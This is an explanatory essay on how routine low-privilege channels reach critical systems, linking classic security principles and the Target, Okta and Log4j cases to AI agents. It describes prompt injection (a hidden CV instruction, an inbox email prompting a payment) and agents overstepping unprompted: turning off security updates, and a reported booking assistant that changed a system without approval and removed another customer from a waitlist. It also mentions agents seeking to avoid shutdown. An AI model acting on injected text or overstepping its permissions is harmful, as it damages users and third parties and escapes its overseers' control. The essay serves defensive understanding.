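# Routine low-privilege channels as routes to critical systems, and the lessons for AI agents

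## Permissions, routine channels and AI agents

Organisations do much of their daily work through routine channels, such as support-ticket queues, contractor portals, shared calendars and log files (records that software keeps of its own activity). These interfaces carry few permissions and get little scrutiny. Critical systems are those whose misuse would do serious harm, such as payment terminals, login services or the systems that distribute a company's software releases. Routine channels sometimes lead to critical systems. In 2013, intruders who had obtained a heating contractor's login reached the payment terminals of the American retailer Target.

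People carried out the earlier intrusions of this kind. More recent cases also involve AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools as well as writing text. An agent may read a calendar, answer a support request or change a customer's record. Most of the ideas that explain both kinds of case are older than AI agents, and two of them come from papers published in 1975 and 1988.

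### Accounts and rights

A privilege is permission for an account or program to read, change or run something. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used an airline to explain why organisations divide privileges. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people the clerk can name. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might not let the clerk print the list, so that a police request for one goes to a manager at the right level.

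A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system. The system checks the credential to establish who is making a request (authentication), then determines what that user may do (authorisation). A thief with a stolen password passes authentication and gets all the owner's permissions.

Many accounts belong to no particular person. Software that makes backups or copies records between databases, for example, logs in through a service account, whose credentials need as much care as a person's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal AI agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

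Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those an account started with. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe the usual distinction between vertical and horizontal escalation. In vertical escalation, an ordinary user gains a higher rank of rights, up to those of the administrator who controls the whole machine. In horizontal escalation, a user gains access to the resources of another user, who may be of the same rank. Horizontal escalation can also be serious, because a user of equal rank may run something important, such as the payroll.

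Lateral movement means going from one account or machine to others inside the same organisation. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that intruders often have to pass through several systems and accounts to reach their objective. They may install their own tools, or they may use legitimate credentials with tools already on the network, which can be harder to spot. The standard defence is segmentation, dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to another.

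### Least privilege

The sixth of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information is least privilege, which says an account or program should hold only the rights its task needs. They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also means that fewer privileged programs can interact in unintended ways, and that investigators have fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a right. Because the argument is mainly about accidents and errors, it applies equally well to a program that goes wrong without an attacker.

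Two other principles on the list bear on the later cases. Under "fail-safe defaults", an account has no access until someone grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake in a rule granting access tends to lock people out, which they notice quickly, while a mistake in a rule forbidding access tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. "Complete mediation" requires a system to check authority at every access. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about saving time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the permission can be withdrawn while the stored result still allows access.

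They offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules, and practice often departs from them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In their hypothetical scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. This happens easily because employees complain quickly when an assistant lacks a right, but not when it has one it never uses.

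### The confused deputy

Least privilege does not deal with a program that needs strong rights and also takes requests from people who lack them. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing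 records.

Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler an extra right for an unrelated purpose. Nobody had stolen a credential, and no single line of the program was plainly wrong. To foresee the trouble, whoever granted that right would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

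Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and could not mark which one a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program with strong rights that uses them for someone who lacks those rights. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer who wanted output in a particular file would have to hand over a token for it, so a customer without a token for the billing file could not direct output there. Hardy's employer built an operating system on this principle, so he had a stake in the remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that remedy.

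An employee who is not allowed to see colleagues' salaries might ask the company's AI assistant to list them. The assistant can read the personnel database because it does administrative work there, so it prints the list. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to define the problem for AI agents. The agent has permission to reach the data but the user does not, and the agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own. Authentication does not catch this because the employee logged in as themselves.

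*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that the assistant would comply because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. The Australian guidance has a more direct example, also hypothetical, in which someone outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

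### Why routine channels get little scrutiny

Security staff have limited time, so they focus on where a mistake would do the most harm. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* (2015) describes how defenders list their assets, rank them and sort them by business function. A ticket queue ranks low on any such list, which is reasonable if the queue is considered by itself.

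The individual actions look harmless as well. A contractor attaches a document, a program copies it, or someone accepts a meeting. Thousands of these events happen every day for legitimate reasons, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at each one. Saltzer and Schroeder noted the related difficulty that people do not discover unwanted access paths in normal use, because they seldom try them.

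Then there is the way organisations review rights, which is usually one account at a time. Take an invented company with three accounts:

| Account | What it may do | Verdict when reviewed alone |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance contractor | Attach documents to repair tickets | Harmless: the contractor sees only repair tickets |
| A filing program's service account | Copy ticket attachments to a shared folder | Harmless: it moves documents and opens nothing else |
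| The payroll program's service account | Read its settings from the same shared folder | Necessary: the program cannot run without settings |

Each verdict is reasonable, but the contractor can influence what arrives in the folder, and the folder's contents affect how the company pays its staff. No account exceeds its rights. The company could break this chain by moving the payroll settings to a folder that the filing program cannot write to. The change is small, but a reviewer has to look at all three rows together to see that it is needed.

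The 1975 paper poses the right question about a user named O'Hara: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" A reviewer checks first whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the rule that decides who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that rule, and so on. Microsoft's article makes the same point about whole networks. In a network, the assets form a graph, meaning a set of points connected by lines, although defenders think of them as a list. The lines are the security relationships along which an intruder travels. A company with 1,000 accounts has 1,000 sets of rights to review, but 999,000 ordered pairs in which one account might affect another, not counting chains of three.

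Phones have had a small version of this problem. Ji and colleagues describe two Android apps, one that can read a user's email credentials and another that can access the internet. Neither app can send the credentials out alone, but the two can if they cooperate.

### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent combines many of these connections in one program. It reads text from many people, including strangers, and acts with its own permissions. According to MITRE's entry on lateral movement in AI environments, agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

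The combination makes prompt injection possible. Someone places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats the text as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

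Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers largely solved it by making the database handle commands and data separately. David C argues that this solution won't work for language models, because a model doesn't separate the two internally and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never go away entirely, and he advises designers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do when someone confuses it. He bases his argument on how the models work and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, but it gives designers good reason not to rely on a filter to protect a critical system.

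Siu and colleagues use a recipe to illustrate another difficulty for filters. When a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the oven temperature is an instruction from an unknown outsider, and the agent ought to follow it. An email that tells the agent to send out all the customer data is also an instruction from an unknown outsider. The two differ in whether the action serves the task the user set, so a filter can't block every outside instruction without making the agent useless, or allow them all without making it dangerous.

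Hardy's compiler was predictable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what has changed since. An agent's decisions depend on the wording of its input and involve chance, so an engineer cannot find the faulty line by reading the program. Authority passes through a chain of people, companies, agents and services. The harmful request arrives inside a document or an email, where it looks like ordinary content. In the paper's example, a user lets one agent read an inbox to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox contains a payment request, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

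The Australian guidance also includes a support queue in another invented scenario. An agent sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts, and the company has connected an outside scheduling component to it without carefully reviewing access rights. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permission checks that it stored at start-up, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Such attacks may be detected late. In the guidance's purchasing scenario, the attacker acts under the trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate.

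### Agents that outsiders mislead and agents that act on their own

In all these examples, a person wanted the harmful result, whether a curious employee, a candidate or an attacker. An agent can also overstep without anyone urging it to. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes threats started by outside adversaries from those that arise from flaws in the agent itself. Siu and colleagues base the distinction on where the goal came from. An agent that acts on a sentence in a stranger's email has taken its goal from the stranger, while a research agent that is assigned to analyse papers but starts recruiting researchers has drifted from its task. In the most serious version, an agent pursues an aim that no user or operator gave it, such as avoiding shutdown.

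Milder cases can occur without such an aim. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical agent, told to keep a system running as much as possible, that turns off security updates because they require restarts. A real incident followed within months. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. No outsider had misled it, and the user got the result they had asked for.

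Agents misled by outsiders and agents that act on their own call for partly different defences. When an outsider misleads an agent, a filter might catch the offending text, or investigators may find it later, but there is no such text when an agent acts on its own. To keep their problem manageable, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their rights only when hostile input prompts them to, so their results do not carry over to an agent like the gym assistant. AI control research designs safeguards meant to hold even if nobody can trust the model, often by concentrating scrutiny on the actions judged most dangerous. Least privilege helps in both situations because it does not depend on why the agent acted. If the gym's system had let each customer's software change only that customer's own entries, the assistant could not have removed anyone else from the list.

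## A heating contractor's account and the Target breach of 2013

Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and heating contractor in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania, had a login to the network of the large US retailer Target. Intruders stole that login, and in the weeks before Christmas 2013 they took the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target's stores. The main official account from the time is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff wrote for its chairman. Target had not yet finished its own investigation, so the staff relied on press reports and security companies' published analyses.

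### What the account was for

The common story that the intruders came in through the stores' heating or air conditioning controls began as a guess. The journalist Brian Krebs first named the contractor on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2014), on 5 February 2014. He wrote that it was not clear why a heating company would need access to Target's network. He quoted an unnamed security expert at a large retailer, who explained that retailers often monitor store temperatures remotely and let suppliers connect to maintain the software.

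The contractor's president replied the next day. In *Statement on Target data breach*, Fazio said the company did not monitor or control Target's equipment remotely, and that its connection was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management". SecurityWeek's *Target HVAC Contractor Says It Was Breached By Hackers* carried the denial alongside comments from security executives who still assumed the contractor had been logging in to heating controls. The Senate staff accepted Fazio's description.

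The difference affects what other companies should learn from the case. A retailer that believed the breach came through heating controls might take its own controls off the network and consider the problem solved. It can't take billing off the network, because suppliers need some way to send invoices.

### Dates and scale

KrebsOnSecurity's sources put the first entry on 15 November. Most later accounts, including Target's, give 12 November.

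| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| At least two months before the breach | Intruders steal the contractor's login by means of infected emails |
| 20 September 2013 | An outside assessor certifies Target under the card industry's security rules |
| 12 November | Intruders enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They try out card-stealing software on a small number of payment terminals |
| 30 November | The software is on most terminals; Target's detection system raises its first urgent alerts |
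| 2 December | More alerts follow, and stolen data starts to leave the network |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the intrusion and clears nearly all its terminals |
| 19 December | Target announces the theft of card data |
| 10 January 2014 | Target announces the theft of up to 70 million customer records |

The customer records held names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, and many were incomplete. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan (2014), testified in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total was at most 98 million. The Senate staff's figure of as many as 110 million customers is too high because they added the two figures and counted those people twice.

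### The kill chain

The Senate staff organised their account around the "kill chain", a framework that divides an intrusion into seven steps. Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced it in 2011. The intruder studies a victim (reconnaissance), prepares a harmful file (weaponisation) and gets it to the victim (delivery). The file runs (exploitation) and leaves a lasting way back in (installation). The intruder then directs the file from outside (command and control) and takes or destroys whatever they came for (actions on objectives).

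An intruder has to complete every step, so defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one of them. The Lockheed Martin researchers argued against the belief that attackers have a built-in advantage. They wanted defenders to study each attempt, including failed ones, work out where they could have noticed or blocked it, and catch the next one earlier.

For Target, the Senate staff identified four main chances to stop the intruders:

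- **The contractor's security.** Investigators told Krebs that the contractor used a free anti-malware program, intended for individual consumers, that did not check files as they arrived. The contractor maintained that its security followed industry practice.
- **Warnings about the intruders' software.** Target's security software raised several automatic warnings that someone was installing harmful programs, and the company appeared not to have responded.
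- **Segmentation.** The intruders appeared to have moved from less sensitive parts of the network to the parts that held customers' data, from which the staff inferred that Target had not isolated those parts properly.
- **Warnings about the way out.** The security software also reportedly identified the outside servers to which the stolen data was to go, and Target did not act on that in time either.

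Going through the chain step by step, the staff also suggested two-factor login, which requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. A former Target vendor manager said Target rarely required it of low-level contractors. With it, the stolen password would probably not have been enough to log in. The staff also proposed letting only approved programs run on Target's machines and watching for a contractor's login in parts of the network unrelated to the contractor's work. They doubted that this monitoring would have caught the intruders, who had probably switched to other accounts by then.

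This kind of analysis always finds missed chances, because the analyst looks for one at every step and already knows the outcome. It does not show which of them a competent company would have taken. The framework also has no separate step for lateral movement. The Senate Commerce Committee staff covered it under "installation", writing that it was unclear how the intruders had got from the billing system to the deeper layers of the network. The staff also did not know how the intruders had reached the 70 million customer records. The public record is therefore least complete on how a minor account led to a critical system.

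### Alerts raised and not acted on

Much more is known about the alerts, mostly because of an investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) cites more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the intrusion. By their account, the detection system worked and someone alerted the security team in Minneapolis, but the team did nothing. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not enabled that feature.

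Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quoted the magazine's conclusion that the alerts of 30 November and 2 December came before any card data had left the network. For the first alert, this fits the Senate timeline, in which the transfers began about two days later, on 2 December. It is less certain for the second alert, which came the same day the transfers began. The terminals had been collecting card details since 27 November, and a response on 30 November might have kept those details inside Target's network.

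Mulligan's testimony suggests that Target's staff misjudged the warning rather than ignored it. Target's systems recorded more than a billion events on an average day, and software cut these to a few hundred for the staff of its security centre to review. Mulligan said that these included some of the intruders' activity and that the staff evaluated it. Staff at the login company Okta had no such warning in 2023 and had to search their logs for downloads.

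Both accounts can be true, since a team that evaluates an alert and dismisses it has also done nothing about it. The Senate staff noted that the alert had a generic name, and that employees might have taken it for a false alarm if the system went off often. Neither the staff nor Mulligan said how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so it's hard to say whether the mistake was careless or ordinary.

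### The September certificate

Target passed its annual security assessment, which covered about 300 requirements, less than two months before the intruders arrived. According to Mulligan's answers in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy* (2014), Trustwave certified the company as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard on 20 September.

The payment card security standard did not require companies to separate the payment network from their other systems, the analyst Avivah Litan told KrebsOnSecurity. It did require two-factor login for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not formally connected to the payment terminals. Trustwave may therefore have applied the rules correctly and still had no reason to examine the contractor's account.

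Trustwave may instead have been wrong to find Target compliant. The Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* reported that Target, in its March 2014 annual filing, said it expected the card networks' investigator to claim that the company had not been compliant. Target settled with all four networks in 2015, so no court decided the question.

### What later findings added

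The strongest later evidence concerns segmentation. Days after discovering the breach, Target hired security consultants from Verizon to test its network from the inside. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their confidential report, which covers the period from 21 December 2013 to 1 March 2014. The consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the payment terminals in stores. A Target spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine. Their contents are consistent with a January 2014 New York Times report in which experts described Target's system as "remarkably open".

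The consultants showed what an intruder could have done once inside, but did not prove what these intruders did. In February 2014 the consultants also tried to break in from the internet and failed. Target had been making repairs by then, so the failed attempt is weak evidence about its outer defences in November. Still, a network that blocks attacks from outside but lets anyone inside move freely is badly exposed to a stolen supplier login.

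In May 2017 Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017) summarises the findings of the states' investigators. The intruders used the stolen credentials to reach a gateway server on or about 12 November, then exploited weaknesses in Target's system to get into a customer service database and install malware. The investigators found that the breach affected more than 41 million card accounts and the contact details of more than 60 million customers.

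This adds the gateway and the database to the route, and the database was probably the source of at least some of the customer records. It doesn't explain how the intruders got from one system to the next. The settlement document doesn't explain this either, because it contains no factual allegations, according to Troutman's *State Attorneys General Reach $18.5M Agreement With Target Over 2013 Data Breach*.

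The State Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* is more useful as a list of repairs. It required Target to separate the systems that handle card data from the rest of its network and to map the connections between the two. The mapping requirement in effect applies Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara to a whole company. Other clauses covered two-factor login for vendor accounts, audits of vendors' security, and log collection. The duties on segmentation and vendor accounts expired after five years, while those on audits and logs had no such limit.

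The lawsuits established very little about what went wrong. In December 2014 a federal judge let the card-issuing banks proceed with their claim. According to Proskauer's *Attention Retailers* (2014), he relied on an allegation that Target had deliberately disabled a security feature. The parties settled before the banks had to prove it.

Shareholders sued the directors and officers separately, and Target appointed two outsiders, a retired chief justice and a law professor, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. The *Memorandum of Law of the Special Litigation Committee* (2016) reports that the two spent 21 months investigating, interviewed 68 witnesses and concluded that suing was not in Target's interests. They weighed commercial and public relations factors as well as legal ones, so their conclusion did not establish that Target's security had been adequate. The judge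 dismissed the case in July 2016 without ruling on that question. The shareholders did not oppose the dismissal, according to The D&O Diary's *Target Corporation Cybersecurity-Related Derivative Litigation Dismissed* (2016). Target's *Form 10-K* (2016) put the cumulative cost of the breach at $291 million, or $201 million after insurance.

### The minor account or the network behind it

The breach involved failures by two companies. The contractor, whose protection seems to have been poor, lost the password that the intruders used to get in. Target had decided that a password was enough, although a second login step would have been easy to add and would have made entry harder. Blaming the breach mainly on the contractor's account is partly reasonable, but it treats these two failures as one.

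The other reading, that weak segmentation and the mishandled alerts caused most of the damage, has better support. A company with many suppliers should expect one of them to lose a password eventually. Mulligan testified that the contractor's credentials gave access only to "the outermost portion of our network". If the intruders had got no further, the breach would have affected only Target's invoicing. They were able to steal card data because they could get from there to the payment terminals, and the theft continued for about two weeks after the first urgent alerts.

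Of these two failures, the weak segmentation seems more important. Acting on the alerts depended on a few people picking out the right one among hundreds on a busy holiday weekend, and even a good team will sometimes pick wrongly. A barrier between the billing and payment systems works even if nobody notices the attack. Target's repairs support this view. By March 2014 it was strengthening the firewalls between parts of its network, extending two-factor login and restricting which programs could run on its terminals.

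Dividing the network might not have been enough to stop the intruders. Mulligan said they had moved through the system with "higher-level credentials", and that Target was still investigating how. A firewall that lets administrators through will also let through an intruder who has an administrator's password. If the intruders crossed into the payment network that way, Target would also have needed separate administrator accounts for each side to stop them.

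## Customer support files and the Okta breach of 2023

Okta, an American company that runs logins for other organisations, kept its customer support system separate from its main service, whereas Target had barely divided the network its intruders crossed. In 2023 an intruder broke into only Okta's support system but still took over administrators' sessions at five of its customers.

Okta had more than 18,000 customers at the time of the 2023 breach. A customer's employees sign in once through Okta and can then open their employer's applications. The customer's Okta administrators can add users and change how everyone in the company logs in, which makes the login service a critical system.

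The support system had the much more modest job of letting customers report faults and attach files. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, explained in the company's first public notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, that support staff routinely asked customers for a browser recording. A browser recording is a file of the traffic between a customer's browser and a website, which lets an engineer reproduce the fault. It can also contain session tokens.

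A session token is a secret that a website gives a browser after the user logs in. The browser sends it back with later requests, so the user doesn't have to enter a password for every page. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US government's standard for digital identity, notes that constant requests for credentials push people towards workarounds. But anyone with a copy of the common kind of token can continue the session without the password or the second login step, until the session ends or the service cancels the token.

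A ticket about a faulty web page could therefore contain the credentials someone needed to act as a company's administrator until the session ended. Customers sent in these files one at a time, at Okta's request, so the credentials entered the support system without anyone at Okta having to decide to store them there.

### What the intruder reached

Okta's main account of the breach is *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). The intruder used a service account that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved to that Google account. Okta thought someone had most likely obtained them by breaking into the employee's Google account or personal device, but it did not establish this.

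From 28 September to 17 October 2023, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files were browser recordings containing session tokens, and the intruder used tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Three of the five published reports: 1Password, which makes a password manager; BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts; and Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure. All three said the intruder had not reached their customers' data.

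### The investigation by date

On 29 September a member of 1Password's IT team received an automatic email suggesting that they had requested a list of administrators. They had not, and 1Password reported the activity to Okta the same day. Okta suspected that 1Password had fallen for a fraudulent message or had malware on a machine. This was a reasonable first guess, because intruders at two casino companies had recently tricked employees into resetting the login protections on Okta administrators' accounts (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023).

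1Password came to suspect its own equipment too. According to its internal *Security Incident report* (2023), Okta's logs showed that the support engineer had opened the uploaded recording only after the misuse. To check whether the log would have captured a download, 1Password's staff downloaded the file from the support case themselves, and a record appeared. That seemed to clear Okta's support staff, so malware on the 1Password employee's laptop became the leading theory, although a scan had found none.

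On 2 October a BeyondTrust administrator uploaded a recording at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes someone was using the administrator's session from a country where the administrator had no previous activity, which is the kind of anomaly that statistical detection of unusual logins is meant to catch. BeyondTrust had stricter rules than Okta's defaults, which kept the intruder out of the main administration pages (BeyondTrust, 2023). The intruder still created a new account, but BeyondTrust's staff disabled it before anyone used it.

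BeyondTrust's staff rarely made browser recordings, so the one uploaded half an hour earlier stood out. By 3 October, BeyondTrust had ruled out its own systems as the source and told Okta that Okta's support organisation was probably compromised. BeyondTrust credits the discovery to monitoring software that it sells, so its account is partly an advertisement, but Okta's timeline matches it on the main dates.

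Okta now had complaints from two security companies, both of which had recently uploaded a browser recording to its support system. Only Okta could see both tickets. The timeline it later published lists several meetings with the two companies but does not mention anyone connecting the recordings. Okta's deputy security chief told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had at first believed BeyondTrust's alert did not result from a breach of Okta's systems.

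A third customer reported suspicious activity on 12 October. The next day BeyondTrust received support logs from Okta, found discrepancies in them and asked for more detail. It also gave Okta an IP address the intruder had used. Okta's investigators used that address to find the service account on 16 October. They disabled it on the 17th and cancelled the tokens in the files they knew the intruder had opened.

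Disabling the service account had stopped new thefts but did not affect the copies that the intruder already held. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) describes how Cloudflare's staff caught someone using a token from one of Cloudflare's support tickets on 18 October. Okta discovered that day that its logs lacked the last hours of the intruder's access. On 19 October, Okta found more stolen files in the complete logs, cancelled their tokens and identified Cloudflare as the fifth target. Cloudflare's file was probably among those missing from the earlier list, though neither company says so.

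By these accounts, four of the five customers noticed the intruder before Okta told them. Cloudflare noticed more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. According to Canahuati's *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (2023), 1Password confirmed the cause on 20 October, three weeks after the odd email.

Customers were better placed than others to spot the misuse, because an employee knows whether they asked for a list of administrators, while a stolen token makes the request look properly authorised to everyone else. The weakness was in how Okta handled their reports. Okta's unheeded alerts came from customers' security teams, whereas Target's had come from its own software. One customer's team repeated its conclusion to Okta for over two weeks.

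### What the log review covered

Bradbury acknowledged that Okta investigated for 14 days without identifying the suspicious downloads in its logs. The support system produced one kind of record when someone opened a file through a support case and another when someone reached it a different way. Okta's investigators first examined the records linked to support cases, but the intruder's downloads had produced the other kind.

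So "no suspicious downloads" was true only of the records they had examined. 1Password's test had the same gap, because its staff tried only the ordinary way of downloading a file, which the log did record. Before relying on an empty result, a reviewer has to list the ways someone could reach the file, try each one, and confirm that it appears in the logs under review. Searching from more than one starting point also helps. Okta made progress once it searched by the intruder's address instead of by support case.

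A related mistake led Okta to underestimate how much the intruder had taken. On 28 September, the first day of access, the intruder had run and downloaded a report on users of the support system. When investigators recreated the report, they left its standard filters on and got a shorter list. In November they noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs. When they removed the filters, the sizes nearly matched.

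The report turned out to list the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta's *Form 8-K* (2023), an investor filing that includes the security team's explanation, states that the report contained no other contact details for 99.6% of these users. Okta had first said that the breach affected less than 1% of its customers, according to Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023).

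The two figures measure different things, and a list of names is far less dangerous than a set of live tokens. But many of the people on the list were Okta administrators, who signed in to the support system with the same accounts they used for their own company's Okta service. About 6% of customers did not require a second login step for administrators. The list would have helped anyone planning fraudulent emails, though Okta had no evidence that anyone had used it for this. An outside firm, Stroz Friedberg, later reviewed the case and found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already reported.

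### Why separation did not protect the tokens' owners

Okta stressed in its first notice that the support system was separate from the production service, which handles customers' logins, and that the incident had not affected production. This seems to be right as a description of Okta's own machines. But the intruder did not need to break into the production service, because that service would accept the tokens it had issued, whoever presented them. Customers' administrators had already copied those tokens into the support system when they uploaded their recordings.

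Segmentation would have helped Target a great deal, but it does not control what people copy between systems as they work. Once a support ticket contains an administrator's token, the ticket needs roughly the same protection as the administrator's account.

A separate support system did protect the contact details of some customers, mainly those with strict US government security requirements. The intruder never got into that system, so those details were not in the stolen report.

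Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, told investors that security work had often gone into the product and its infrastructure, and that the company now had to do more to secure its broader operations (Refinitiv, *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call*, 2023). Okta postponed most of its new products by about 90 days to concentrate on this.

Okta also had an earlier warning about support in particular. In 2022 a hacking group gained access to the workstation of a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor. Okta (2022) responded with a plan to tighten security at contractors with access to its support systems and to improve its incident response and communication with customers, and declared the plan complete that October. The intruder in 2023 instead used one of Okta's own service accounts.

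### The remedies

Okta announced four changes in early November 2023 and a limit on the length of administrators' sessions later that month.

| Change | What it would have prevented | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the service account | Any further downloads through it | Tokens the intruder had already copied |
| Blocking personal Google profiles in the browser on work laptops | Probably the loss of the password, if Okta's explanation is correct | Other ways of losing a password |
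| More monitoring of the support system | Perhaps much of the delay in finding the downloads | The theft of files before anyone responded |
| Making administrators log in again when their network changes | Most use of stolen tokens from elsewhere | Customers who had not switched the feature on |
| Ending administrators' sessions after 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity | Use of older tokens | Quick misuse of a session still in use |

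The fourth change is the most valuable because it works no matter how the token leaked. The intruder at BeyondTrust acted within half an hour, so the 12-hour limit would not have stopped them. NIST describes a stronger measure, in which the user's device proves cryptographically that it holds the session secret without sending it, so a stolen browser recording would be of little use.

None of the five changes keeps tokens out of support files. Okta advised customers to remove the tokens before sharing a recording, which leaves the job to people who are busy trying to get a fault fixed. Cloudflare released a free tool to do this, which it discussed in *This Week in NET* (2023). Okta could presumably have run a similar filter on every upload. It later said it was changing how long the support system kept data, which should at least reduce how much collects there.

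Okta should also have protected the service account better. Such accounts generally can't use an ordinary second login step, because software has no phone to approve a login with. KrebsOnSecurity's November article (2023) quoted the journalist Dan Goodin, who argued that Okta should have restricted the addresses the account could connect from and changed its credentials regularly.

Later events support the first of those suggestions. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to their customer databases at the software company Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's own Salesforce system and failed, mainly because Okta restricted which network addresses could connect.

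After the Okta breach of 2023, Cloudflare's staff meant to replace every credential that might have leaked, but they missed one token and three service accounts, which they wrongly believed were unused. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that an intruder began trying these on 14 November and used them to reach the company's internal wiki, bug database and some of its source code. Cloudflare's security team received an automatic alert on 23 November and had shut the intruder out by the next day. The company then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, searched its bug tickets and code for other credentials, and deleted all the browser recordings that staff had uploaded to the wiki.

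In the Drift thefts of 2025, attackers copied text from Cloudflare's customer support cases. Cloudflare (2025) warned customers that the cases could contain access tokens. It found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The tokens had collected in its support cases even though few companies had better reason to know of that risk.

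## Log messages and the Log4j flaw of 2021

In December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a free library that many programs use to keep their logs. The flaw let people break into systems without a login, whereas the intruders at Target and Okta had started with somebody else's.

### Who writes a log

A log has a line for each event in a piece of software, such as a login, an error or a page request. Telemetry is the wider term for the records and measurements that software sends to its operators, usually through a central store, so that they can monitor it remotely. Because logs and telemetry are for the operators' use, people can easily overlook that outsiders may also influence what goes into them.

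Much of the text in a log comes from outside. When a visitor mistypes a username, the login program may record what they typed. A web server commonly records which page someone asked for and which browser they appear to be using, and a shop may log its customers' searches. All of these people can add text to a log without having an account or permission to read it.

*Security*, by Log4j's maintainers at Apache Logging Services, sorts what goes into a log by who controls it. The organisation running the software controls the settings and the programmer controls the labels, and the library trusts both. Users control the content, which the library does not trust. It must still accept any content, because if it rejected strange text, an attacker could send some to disrupt the service. Defenders also want such text in the log, since it may be the only trace of an attack.

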